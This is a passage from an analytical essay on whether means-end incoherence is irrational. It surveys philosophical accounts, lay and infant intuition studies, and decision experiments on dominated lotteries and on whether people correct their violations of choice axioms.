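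The appeal to self-governance has another problem besides the difficulty about people who can't change their ends. Other reasons can outweigh Ana's reason to govern herself, but her attitudes seem to break a rule however much she gains from them. If the eccentric's money outweighs that reason, she has no reason on balance to change her attitudes, yet she is just as inconsistent. Self-governance can therefore explain why she should usually care about being consistent, but not why her attitudes clash even when she has stronger reasons to keep them.

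The philosopher R. J. Wallace holds that nobody can intend to do something without believing that it is possible. Suppose Ana intends to arrive by noon, so she believes that she can. She also believes that she can do so only if she intends to take the express, and that she doesn't intend to take it. These beliefs can't all be true, and Wallace traces the fault in her intentions to this contradiction. He thinks the resulting constraint rules out this combination of intentions and beliefs, but doesn't give her a reason to take the express.

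Raz is willing to grant the contradiction but doubts that it explains what is wrong. Believing that something impossible is possible usually does harm by making people waste effort on it. But the inconsistent person makes no effort, so her supposed failing protects her from this harm. Wallace's account also has trouble with someone who intends both to go to tonight's game and not to go. Her intentions clash, but she may be right that each is possible. The account also doesn't cover Ana's original case, because preferring noon doesn't commit her to any false belief.

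John Brunero defends means-end coherence as a requirement in its own right, one that doesn't reduce to other reasons or to rules about belief. Like Fink, he appeals to what the attitudes need in order to succeed. If Ana intends to arrive by noon, believes she will do so only if she intends to take the express, and doesn't intend to take it, then either her belief is false or her intention will fail. This easily covers optional aims, because an intention to take the left-hand can of beans may fail in the same way. But it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to become consistent. Whether a failed intention matters depends on what was intended, and nobody should regret it if the poisoner's plans fail.

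Alex Worsnip thinks that considerations of coherence give us reasons to deliberate in a certain way. When Ana plans her journey, she has a reason to treat the combination of preferring noon, believing the timetable and preferring the local as off-limits, and to choose among the combinations that remain. This avoids the problem of mixing evidence with other reasons, because the reason is neither evidence for her beliefs nor a point in favour of either train. Worsnip can also answer Raz, because ruling out one combination need not favour any particular way of avoiding it, so the murderer gets no reason to buy poison.

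Worsnip's critics will ask why Ana should rule the combination out. He answers that it is simply fitting to structure deliberation this way. All explanations end somewhere, but a sceptic could fairly complain that this one adds very little to the claim in dispute. It also seems most relevant while Ana is still making up her mind. If she settled her preferences years ago and isn't deliberating about them, a reason about how to deliberate applies to her only once she reopens the question.

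Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that practical rationality has a structure of its own, but denies that it consists in fitting means to ends. Someone who knocks before entering a friend's room respects her friend's privacy *by* knocking, and need not be using the knock as a means of promoting privacy. Sylvan would explain the rationality of many such choices by the values for whose sake people make them. On this approach, if Ana prefers arriving at noon for the sake of seeing her friend, her mistake in preferring the local is that she doesn't follow through on valuing the friendship. This is an attractive description of that case, but the approach has less to offer if Ana simply likes arriving at noon, and a train is about as clear an example of a means as there is.

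### Who accepts which claim?

Nearly all of these philosophers accept that means-end incoherence is irrational, though Kolodny and Kiesewetter attribute the irrationality to a fault in at least one of the agent's attitudes. The philosophers disagree more about whether the incoherence gives the agent a reason to change, and about what she stands to lose.

| | Does the conflict give her a reason to change? | What might it cost her? |
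|---|---|---|
| Raz | No | People prone to it are less likely to achieve their ends |
| Kolodny | No, but she ought to correct whichever attitude is at fault | Perhaps nothing, even in the long run |
| Kiesewetter | No, but she has reasons against particular attitudes | Wasted resources, if she keeps an intention she won't carry out |
| Wallace | It puts a constraint on the combination, but gives no reason to take the means | A false belief |
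| Bratman | Yes, if she is able to change | A failure to govern herself |
| Brunero | It breaks a requirement, which may or may not give her a reason | A false belief or a failed intention |
| Worsnip | Yes, a reason to rule the combination out when she deliberates | His account doesn't depend on a cost |

Kolodny doubts that a tendency towards consistency brings people closer, in the long run, to doing what they have reason to do, because they can become consistent by dropping a good aim as easily as by dropping a bad one. Raz makes the more modest claim that someone who regularly neglects the means to her ends will probably achieve fewer of them, whatever they are worth.

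Inconsistency leads even less reliably to exploitation. A money pump needs an exploiter who knows the victim's preferences in detail, and hardly anyone will ever meet such a person. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that many philosophers therefore think exploitability is a symptom of irrationality rather than an explanation of what makes the preferences irrational.

The most direct disadvantage for Ana is that she arrives three hours later, if she is right about the timetable. But if lunch with her friend and the walk with her brother are equally worthwhile, she may lose nothing of value by arriving at three.

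## Do people without philosophical training judge it irrational?

The philosophers who call Ana irrational could be using the word in a technical sense that other people don't share. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have asked people what they count as rational, and the results partly support the usage of those who call Ana irrational.

### Means, prudence and morality

Grüning and Beisbart, in *What are the standards of practical rationality for laypeople?*, compared three standards for decisions: whether a decision serves the agent's given goals, whether it is prudent, and whether it is moral. When participants ranked the standards by their similarity to rationality, serving the agent's goals came first. But when they evaluated particular decisions in which the standards conflicted, they judged the moral decisions more rational than those that prioritized prudence or the agent's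 goals.

Grüning and Beisbart conclude that people's judgments of rationality depend on what they are evaluating. For example, someone might say that rationality in general is a matter of taking the means to one's ends, but deny that it would be rational for the man who can get his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing it to steal it. She compares standards when she answers the general question, but when she judges the theft she is evaluating a whole decision, and she may let everything she holds against it affect her answer.

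Other explanations could reconcile the results. People may avoid calling a theft rational because it sounds like approval. Or they may assume that the man also cares about being honest, so stealing wouldn't serve his goals. They would then be applying the instrumental standard both times, but to goals the story didn't mention.

The word "rational" seems to carry some social approval. *What Is Rationality, Whom Is It Ascribed To* used word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them, trained on 840 billion words of internet text. It found that rationality has one component related to logic and analysis and another related to trust between people.

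People largely leave social concerns out of "rational" when they contrast it with "reasonable". Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) found in *Folk standards of sound judgment* that people describe a rational person as logical, analytical and unemotional, and a reasonable one as honest, kind and fair. In one experiment, participants predicted behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For reasonable people, 303 participants predicted cooperation and 84 predicted defection. For rational people, they split almost evenly, with 190 predicting cooperation and 197 defection. If participants had equated rationality with getting the most for oneself, nearly all should have predicted that rational people would defect.

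Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, that people prefer rational deliberation for roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable deliberation for roles with ill-defined ones. Ana's choice is very well defined, since she has two trains, two arrival times and one thing that matters to her, and no moral question arises. So these studies give some reason to expect that people would call her irrational, though none of them tested a case like hers.

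### Coherence against reasons

Messerli and Reuter (2024), in *Rationality Meets Facts*, tested whether people connect rationality more closely with coherent attitudes or with good reasons. In one of their stories, 70-year-old Anne believes both that the current flu can harm her, as her doctor told her, and that it can't, as her neighbour told her. She realises that these beliefs can't both be true and gives one up. Some participants read that she went on believing the doctor, and others the neighbour. A parallel story was about Chris and whether astrology is scientific.

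Participants rated how rational it was to give up the belief, from −3 (not at all) to 3 (completely). The average was 2.06 when the agent kept the well-supported belief and −1.73 when the agent kept the badly supported one. Messerli and Reuter argue that a coherence theory predicts no such difference, since the agent ends up consistent either way.

They had recruited 401 people but excluded 218 for wrong answers to control questions about whether the agent's beliefs still conflicted and whether the agent's reasons were good. The averages therefore come from the minority who understood the stories as the experimenters intended.

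This result is little threat to the view that rationality requires coherence. Brunero answered the symmetry objection by saying that someone can satisfy one requirement of rationality by violating another, and Anne does this if she trusts her neighbour over her doctor. Nobody asked the participants whether she was irrational while she still held both beliefs. The experiment shows that people think some ways of resolving a conflict are better than others, and most defenders of coherence agree.

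Messerli and Reuter consider another objection, that siding with the neighbour may create a new conflict among Anne's beliefs, since she presumably believes that doctors know more about flu than neighbours do. To test this, they varied whether Chris lived in a village where everyone believes in astrology or in one where nobody does. The village made no significant difference to the ratings, but the quality of his reasons again did. However, their statistics imply a sample of only 58 people across four conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The villagers' beliefs are also only indirect evidence of what Chris himself believes.

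In their last experiment, the evidence for two contradictory beliefs was meant to be equally good. Some participants read a story about Laura. She reads one historian who argues that economic factors were the main cause of a war and another who argues that they weren't, and she comes to believe both. Other participants read a similar story about stocks. The 221 participants said whether it was more rational to give up one of the beliefs or to keep both, and then whether either belief had better evidence. Of those who thought one did, only 20% favoured keeping both. Of those who saw no difference, 54% did, which is not significantly more than half.

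Messerli and Reuter take this as mild support for the view that reasons matter more. The support is very mild, because participants couldn't choose to give up both beliefs and suspend judgement, which is the response that balanced evidence most naturally suggests. Some who chose "stick with both" may only have meant that Laura should keep both historians' views in mind.

All of these stories concern contradictory beliefs. None involves a preference between two actions, let alone the combination of attitudes that makes Ana inconsistent. The results may carry over to some extent. For example, people would probably think better of Ana if she switched to the express than if she talked herself out of believing the timetable. But we can't infer from these results what people think of her while she still has all the attitudes that make her inconsistent.

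### Judging one's own choice

In *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, Messerli, Fink and Reuter (2022) ran a closer test by asking people about themselves. Participants imagined either that a colleague brings their favourite pastries to work while they are on a diet, or that a favourite film is starting when they need to write a job application letter. They rated how valuable each option was, all things considered, from 0 to 10, then said what they would do and rated how rational their choice was, again from −3 to 3.

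Of the 505 people whose answers counted, 121 chose the pastry or the film, and 54 of these had rated the other option as more valuable. Only 19 of the 384 who chose the diet or the letter had rated the pastry or the film higher. People who chose against their own valuation considered themselves less rational.

The experimenters then ran the film story again with 302 new participants, this time setting a midnight deadline for the letter so that nobody could plan to write it the next day. The average ratings were:

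| | Choice fits own valuation | Choice goes against own valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | +2.43 | +0.50 |
| Watches the film | −0.50 | −1.71 |

In both rows, people judge their choice less rational if they had rated the other option higher. But they also judge watching the film less rational than writing the letter. Among people who value the film more, those who write the letter anyway consider themselves more rational than those who watch the film. In the first experiment, which option people chose affected the ratings much more than whether the choice fitted their valuation.

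Messerli and colleagues suggest that people also care whether they are doing what they ought to do. They explain the ranking by counting how many of three requirements each group satisfies:

- not to intend one option while valuing another more;
- to intend what one judges one ought to do;
- not to value anything above what one judges one ought to do.

The experimenters count the four groups, in order of their ratings, as satisfying three, two, one and none of these requirements. This seems to be a mistake. Suppose, as they do, that everyone judges that she ought to write the letter. Then someone who watches the film but values the letter more satisfies the last requirement, and someone who writes the letter but values the film more violates it. So every group except the top one satisfies exactly one requirement. The ranking does follow if we drop the last requirement and assume that doing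 what one ought to do counts for more than choosing what one values. Even so, the experimenters assumed, without asking, that participants thought they ought to write the letter.

Like Ana, these people chose what they rated lower. Hardly any of them wanted to change their decision afterwards. But the film gives its viewer something she wants, whereas Ana wants nothing that only the local provides. Some participants may also have taken "valuable" to mean good for their career, in which case they may have preferred the film overall. Messerli and colleagues reply that such people would have had no reason to rate themselves as less rational. But they could have had one, since someone can do what she most wants and still think it imprudent. The study is good evidence that people see something wrong with choosing against their own valuation, but it doesn't isolate Ana's problem.

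### What infants expect

Children may expect people to take suitable means to their ends even before they can talk. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed infants animations in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. After the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The ball then either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, although they had seen the jump many times, apparently because the ball no longer needed to jump to reach the other ball.

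According to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research, infants make sense of the ball's jump in this way by nine months at the latest. In one experiment it describes, infants of six to eight months saw a hand reach for an object. They looked longer when the hand needlessly moved other things out of the way first than when the arm bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. Efficiency seemed to matter more to them than whether the movement was physically possible.

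Researchers have also tried to rule out the explanation that infants just get used to a movement. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports an experiment in which one group of infants watched an agent go round a wall to reach an object, and another group watched it take the same path with no wall there. The experimenters predicted that only the infants who had seen the wall would treat the object as the agent's goal, and so look longer when the agent later went to a different object. According to the review, studies using similar methods suggest that inefficient movement may prevent infants of seven to twelve months from seeing an action as directed at a goal.

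Researchers disagree about how much understanding this involves. Infants may rely on experience of their own movements. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* notes that they look ahead to the goal of a human hand from about seven months, but do so for a mechanical claw only some months later, and that they predict actions better if they can already perform them. This explanation fits the snaking arm less well, since no infant has reached for anything that way. Infants might also have learned from watching people that things usually move directly towards where they end up.

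Looking longer at an event shows that an infant noticed something after it happened, whereas looking ahead to where an agent is going shows a prediction. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* measured both in the same infants and found that the two measures can give different results. A long look at the pointless jump therefore doesn't establish that the infant had predicted a straight path.

Even if infants expect efficiency, they need not think an inefficient agent has done anything wrong. They may conclude that the ball wasn't trying to reach the other ball, much as people who hear about Ana guess that she likes the view from the local. The infant studies therefore support Davidson's and Lewis's idea that we work out what others want by assuming their actions suit their ends, but they don't show that anyone whose actions don't suit their ends is irrational.

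### What can intuitions establish?

Suppose a survey described Ana exactly and nearly all respondents called her irrational. *Rational choice* explains why this might not persuade her. Like Ahmed's causal theorist with the psychopath button, she could grant that her choice is unintuitive and ask why she should care. She would have learned how other people use the word "irrational", but nothing new about the trains or what she wants.

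The usual reply is that we need intuitions to know what the word "rational" refers to. If a theory of rationality implied that Ana is rational and that everyone who catches the faster train to arrive sooner is irrational, we would suspect it was a theory of something else. Broome thinks theories of rationality should fit the ordinary concept. Messerli and colleagues add that ordinary speakers know the concept well, since "rational" is about as common in a large collection of American English as "generous" or "delicious". They also warn against relying on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who may not be representative.

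Although "rational" is a common word, people apply it to several things: logical thinking, getting what one wants, doing what one ought and, it seems, being trustworthy. Messerli and Reuter recommend building any unified theory of rationality around reasons. Someone who accepts the distinction between structural and substantive rationality doesn't need a unified theory, and can say that participants were judging both kinds at once.

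Ahmed agrees that intuitions matter for defining the everyday word "rational", but his own aim is to work out what is required by one feature we associate with rationality: irrational people have a reason to change that they can appreciate. A survey couldn't refute the result, because Ana would violate his stability condition even if most people saw nothing wrong with her. But he does rely on ordinary thought to pick out that feature. If hardly anyone connected it with rationality, "rational" would be a misleading name for what he defines, though Ana would still have the same problem.

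Even if everyone judged Ana irrational, that wouldn't tell us why she is, since Kolodny's error theory predicts the same reaction. It would also be hard to ensure that participants judged the right case. Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues argue from six experiments that people think of reasoning as a partly independent process, which a person can use but not override to form new rational attitudes. If so, participants may doubt that Ana could prefer the local for no reason and supply a reason for her. A good survey would have to ask what else they think she cares about, and would probably have to exclude many of them based on their answers.

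## Do people fall into the inconsistency, and do they correct it when shown?

People who hear about Ana may assume she has a hidden reason for taking the local, so watching what they choose for themselves may be more revealing. Few experiments, if any, reproduce her case exactly. In the closest ones, people choose between two gambles for money, one of which is better by almost any standard. Someone who wants more money but takes the worse gamble is in a position like Ana's if she can see that it is worse.

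### Dominance in plain view and in disguise

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran such a test in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Participants chose between two boxes of marbles, and the colour of a marble drawn at random would determine what they won or lost.

| Marbles | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| 90% white | $0 | $0 |
| 6% red | Win $45 | Win $45 |
| 1% green | Win $30 | Win $45 |
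| 1% blue | Lose $15 | Lose $10 |
| 2% yellow | Lose $15 | Lose $15 |

The second box is at least as good for every colour and better for two of them. All 88 participants chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman then shortened the descriptions by merging marbles that had the same result, and gave the new version to 124 people:

| First box | Second box |
|---|---|
| 90% white, $0 | 90% white, $0 |
| 6% red, win $45 | 7% red, win $45 |
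| 1% green, win $30 | 1% green, lose $10 |
| 3% yellow, lose $15 | 2% yellow, lose $15 |

Each box offers the same chances as before, but this time 58% chose the first. Anyone who reads across the rows will notice that green wins $30 in one box and loses $10 in the other, but may miss that the small differences in the red and yellow rows more than make up for the difference in green.

Michael Birnbaum has produced even higher rates with a similar trick. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example of the kind of pair he designed. One lottery offers a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19. The other offers a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19. The first looks attractive because its middle prize is $16, not $3. But suppose we split the chances into matching pieces:

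| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $2 |
| 5% | $2 | $3 |
| 5% | $16 | $19 |
| 85% | $19 | $19 |

In Birnbaum's experiments, roughly 70% of students chose the dominated lottery when he left the chances unsplit, but only about 10% did when he split them, which made it obvious that the other lottery was better.

So people often take a dominated option when they have to work out that it is dominated, but rarely when they can see that it is. Ana believes that the local gets in later, whereas most of those who chose the worse box probably didn't believe that it was worse. They had the information they needed to form that belief but hadn't put it together, and some may have believed that their box was better. Their mistake is then closer to that of the woman who pours petrol into her tonic, except that they could have found it by arithmetic. Nobody failed the first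 version of the marble problem, which is the better test of Ana's combination of belief and preference.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversals seem to be a more persistent inconsistency. Suppose one bet gives an 8 in 9 chance of $4 and another gives a 1 in 9 chance of $40. Many people would rather play the safer bet, yet they ask a higher price for the long shot when they imagine selling each one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

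Say that someone asks $3 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, she is in a circle:

1. She values the long shot as much as $6.
2. She prefers $6 to $3.
3. She values the safer bet as much as $3.
4. So she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safer bet.

But the prices may not express her preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed amount of cash. If our seller would take $5 over the long shot, she overpriced it when she asked for $6. They attributed about two thirds of the reversals to overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth to genuinely circular preferences.

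Overpricing can resemble Ana's mistake. In many of these experiments the experimenter draws an offer at random, and the participant sells if the offer is at least as high as her price. If she asks for $6 and the offer is $5, she keeps a bet she would rather have exchanged for $5. If she had asked for $5, she would have made the trade. But she is practically inconsistent only if she understood this when she named her price, and people used to haggling may well think a high asking price can only help.

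In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim draws a different lesson from preference reversals. Psychologists have found that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them, so it may be unreasonable to demand that a person's preferences across all pairs of options fit together. Kim proposes a minimal demand that the attitudes someone relies on in pursuing a particular goal must cohere. Beyond that minimum, people are more or less rational depending on how widely their attitudes cohere. Someone who picks a bet to play and later tries to get a good price for another may be pursuing two goals, and she can meet the minimal demand in each.

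This is a sensible view of people who have never compared their choices with their prices, but it defends Ana less well. When she chooses between the trains, she cares only about when she arrives, so her ranking of the arrival times and her choice of train serve the same goal. She could reply that buying a ticket serves some other goal, but then she would care about something besides the arrival time.

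### A dominated lottery that avoids regret

In Birnbaum's pairs, it is hard to find any reason for taking the dominated lottery. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden used a pair in 1992 for which there may be one. Herweg and colleagues give it in euros, with three times the original payoffs:

| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
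| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

To check for stochastic dominance, we add up the chances of each payoff and ignore the states:

| Chance of winning | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least €9 | 62% | 58% |
| At least €30 | 20% | 20% |

L1 gives a better chance than L2 of winning at least €9 and the same chance of winning €30, so it stochastically dominates L2. Its average payoff is €9.78, against €9.42 for L2. But L1 doesn't dominate state by state, since L2 pays more in states 1 and 4. In the original experiment, 42% of 90 participants chose L2.

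They may have wanted to avoid regret. Whoever takes L1 and finds herself in state 4 gets nothing, and knows that she could have had €30. The worst that can happen with L2 is state 2, where she gets €9 and has missed €21. Suppose her regret grows with the square of the amount she misses. The expected size of this quantity is

- for L1: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 194.58;
- for L2: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.22.

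L1 is better than L2 by 36 cents but worse by 72.36 units of regret. If she would pay more than about half a cent to avoid each unit of regret, L2 is the better choice for her.

Such a person isn't practically inconsistent. For her, winning nothing after turning down €30 is a different outcome from simply winning nothing, and she takes the lottery she thinks gives her the better prospect of the outcomes she cares about. Even if she felt no regret, she wouldn't be knowingly taking a worse outcome in every state. To call her inconsistent, a critic must also assume that she cares only about the money and doesn't mind which state brings it.

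Rearranging the states lets us distinguish her from someone who has simply miscalculated. Suppose both lotteries pay €30 in the same 20% of cases, €9 in the same 38%, and nothing in another 38%. In the remaining 4%, L1 pays €9 and L2 pays nothing. Each lottery's probabilities are unchanged, but there is no longer any state in which she would regret choosing L1. If she understands this and still takes L2, she is in Ana's position or very near it.

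Herweg and colleagues ran a similar test. They showed 237 students in Bonn the pair above and a second pair of the same type, with the payoff in each state visible, and 52% chose a dominated lottery at least once. Another 112 students saw the same lotteries as lists of amounts and chances, with no information about states, and none of them chose a dominated lottery.

The plain lists removed the comparisons that could cause regret, but they also made the dominance much easier to see, so regret may not explain the 52%. Another result from the same study is evidence against regret. About half of the 237 had seen the states as columns of a table, which makes it easy to compare the two payoffs in each state. The rest had read a separate description of each lottery, which makes this harder. In earlier experiments, people showed much less sign of avoiding regret with separate descriptions, but here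 the two groups chose dominated lotteries about equally often. Some people probably did choose L2 to avoid regret, though many may just have failed to add up the chances.

### Early attempts to change people's minds

On Gilboa's test, a choice is irrational for someone if she wants to change it once she understands the analysis. An experimenter can't tell from people's first choices which ones they would stand by, so applying the test requires going back to ask them.

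In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business executives choices designed to tempt them into violating various axioms, then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, read this work as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. They also point out that such studies had few participants and weak or no incentives. In a free conversation, executives may also give way to an expert on decisions out of politeness.

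In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people questions modelled on Allais's lotteries. Those who had violated the independence axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. When they answered again, violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. Many people therefore read the argument for independence and were not persuaded, though the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

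In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, presenting the same decision in several forms. For example, one form might spread the risk over two stages and another might combine the stages into one. The students then saw their conflicting answers side by side and could reconsider them. The experimenters explained the conflict but never stated an axiom, so students couldn't defer to a rule just because an expert had proposed it. On average, the reconsidered answers were more consistent with all the axioms of expected utility theory except one concerning regret. These choices were also hypothetical.

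### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted the participants themselves to say which axioms they accepted before anyone told them that they had violated one. Their main experiment, with 110 people at Ohio State University, had three stages:

1. Participants saw simple diagrams of rules for choosing between lotteries. They could adopt a rule, in which case it might later make a choice for them, or keep the choice for themselves.
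2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to produce violations.
3. Whenever someone had adopted a rule and then broken it, she saw the rule and her choices together. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were their opposites, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 11% of the time, which suggests that they weren't just accepting whatever the experimenters offered.

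Adopting a rule didn't help people to keep it. Dominance was the most popular, with 90% of participants adopting it, but 85% of those broke it at least once. All four questions about dominance used Birnbaum's trick. What people did about their violations depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Violations | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the same choice when asked twice | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
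| Condition α | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |

(Branch independence is a relative of independence that concerns replacing one shared part of two lotteries with another. The remaining violations were those where someone changed both the rule and the choices, or changed the choices without making them fit.)

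Across all six rules, people changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards, but they do not claim that all of them are. They suspect that fatigue led some people to leave conflicts alone. In a version where it cost $1 to decline a rule, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

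People corrected their violations of dominance least, which is odd because they had liked dominance most. Perhaps they didn't see how it applied. Nielsen and Rehbeck's diagram presented dominance as a choice between mixtures. If you prefer one lottery to another, you should prefer a mixture that gives you a better chance of the one you prefer. To apply this to Birnbaum's pair, a participant has to recognise the two lists of prizes as mixtures of that kind, which is at least as hard as splitting the chances.

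It is also somewhat unclear why people changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version of the experiment online with 500 people, concentrating on the independence axiom and its opposite. When people had adopted independence and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases. The rate was the same when they had adopted the opposite of independence and broken that. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. So some of the people who changed their choices may have done so only because they trusted the rule or wanted to end the conflict.

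### Arguing for both sides

The disagreement over the independence axiom led Humphrey and Kruse to repeat Slovic and Tversky's test with real money and 147 people. At first, 87 people obeyed the axiom and 60 violated it. Those who had obeyed it then read Allais's argument against it, and those who had violated it read the argument for it. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 violators obeyed the axiom, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now violated it, so the total number of violators rose from 60 to 61.

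The arguments did change how people violated the axiom. Before reading them, people departed from it in the two possible directions about equally. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 departed in the direction Allais defended and only 11 in the other, for which they had been given no argument. People seem to have dropped violations they couldn't make sense of and kept, or even acquired, ones they had seen a reason for.

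Gilboa would probably count many of these 50 as rational for themselves, since they had seen an analysis of their choice, at least from one side, and stood by it. But the argument from stability also gave people who break independence a reason to change if they care only about what they can still get. Humphrey and Kruse's participants never faced that argument. They made both choices at the outset, with no later stage at which they might abandon one of their plans.

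### Bonn: deliberate violations

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the axioms seem more appealing than they are. A sensible rule stands out among nonsensical ones, and the word "rule" may suggest that one ought to follow it. Birnbaum's pairs work like optical illusions, so nobody would want to defend being fooled by them. Only people who had adopted a rule got the chance to reconsider, which left out anyone who had rejected the axiom from the start.

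They therefore changed the design. They offered only four standard axioms and called them "choice assistants". They used lotteries for which the wish to avoid regret might justify violating an axiom. Everyone could reconsider every choice, including those that had obeyed the axioms, and saw all their choices about one axiom together.

They then classified a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up wanting the assistant, and as intentional if she kept violating it and ended up not wanting the assistant. They set the less clear combinations aside.

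| Axiom | Wanted it at first | Violated it at least once | Intentional, as a share of the clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Same chances, same choice | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Taking all four axioms together, 70% of the clear violations were intentional. Dominance was the exception, with mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

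"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Suppose a participant doesn't understand the diagram for an axiom, so she prefers to choose for herself. She then violates the axiom, and at the final stage she changes nothing because she is tired. She counts as an intentional violator. If she had wanted the assistant at first and then also changed nothing, her case would have been classed as unclear. Herweg and colleagues respond to the worry about fatigue by pointing out that 29% of the intentional violators had changed their minds about the assistant. That is good evidence about those people, but not about the other 71%, who had declined the assistant from the beginning.

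### Montpellier: no clear correction of dominance

Bayle and colleagues reran the original analysis on Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and got the same results, but they objected that it treated one person's many decisions as if they came from different people. They also objected that it gave some axioms more weight than others, since there were four questions about dominance and only one about branch independence.

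They recalculated the results separately for each axiom. For each person who had adopted and broken a rule, they calculated the share of her violations that she corrected by changing her lottery choices, and compared it with the same share for the opposite rule. People corrected their choices significantly more often to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and condition α. The difference was not significant for dominance, independence, branch independence or making the same choice twice.

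Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only condition α. People who had adopted α and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among people who had adopted and broken its opposite. This difference was much smaller than in the original laboratory data. Online, 51% of participants adopted the opposite of α, compared with 12% in the laboratory, possibly because many of them didn't understand the diagrams.

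They conclude that people treat only some violations as mistakes, and that violations of dominance are not among these. They suggest that people don't recognise when they have broken a rule about mixtures because such rules are too complicated.

### Do people correct dominated choices or not?

The two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about dominance. For Herweg and colleagues it is the axiom whose violations people are most likely to regard as mistakes, whereas Bayle and colleagues find no evidence that people regard them as mistakes at all. The experiments behind these conclusions differ in nearly every respect:

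| | Data that Bayle and colleagues reanalysed | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated lotteries | Birnbaum's type, with the dominance in disguise | Loomes's type, with a possible reason to take the worse lottery |
| Statement of the rule | A choice between mixtures | A better chance of winning at least any given amount |
| Who could reconsider | People who adopted the rule and broke it | Everyone |
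| How they reconsidered | One violation at a time | All choices about the axiom together |
| What counts in favour of "mistake" | More correction than for the opposite rule | More correction than intentional violation |

People behaved more similarly in the two studies than the conclusions suggest. A like-for-like comparison includes only the Bonn participants who initially wanted the dominance assistant. Of these 196 people, 102 then violated dominance. Herweg and colleagues don't give a full breakdown of this group, but their other figures imply that about 40% corrected their choices and kept the assistant, about 20% gave up the assistant and kept violating dominance, and the other 40% did something less clear. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, people corrected 29% of their dominance violations, dropped the rule in 21% of cases and left 49% unchanged.

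(Herweg and colleagues put the intentional share of the clear cases in this group at 12.8%. That looks like a misprint for 32.8%. Only 22 people who had declined the assistant violated dominance at all, so at least 12 of the 34 intentional violators must have wanted it at first, and that alone would make the share about 23%.)

In both experiments, people who had accepted dominance and then broken it were more likely to correct their choices than to reject the rule, and a large group did neither. The higher correction rate in Bonn fits the idea that the rule was easier to apply there, because participants could check the chances of winning at least €9 without thinking about mixtures.

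Most of the disagreement comes from the last row of the table. Bayle and colleagues ask whether people correct their choices more for a sensible rule than for a silly one. The question is fair, because someone who would also switch to a dominated lottery to follow a rule may not have understood why dominance matters. But only 9% of the 110 participants, or about ten people, had adopted the opposite of dominance. They broke that rule 16 times and changed their choices to fit it in seven of those cases. With so few cases, even a large difference could fail to be statistically significant. Bayle and colleagues make this point about the rule of making the same choice twice, whose opposite hardly anyone adopted, and it applies almost as strongly to dominance.

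Their result therefore gives little reason to think that people *endorse* taking a dominated lottery. But it does show that we can't tell from Nielsen and Rehbeck's data whether the people who corrected their choices had seen what was wrong with those choices. The Bonn study had no opposite rule for comparison, so the same doubt applies to it.
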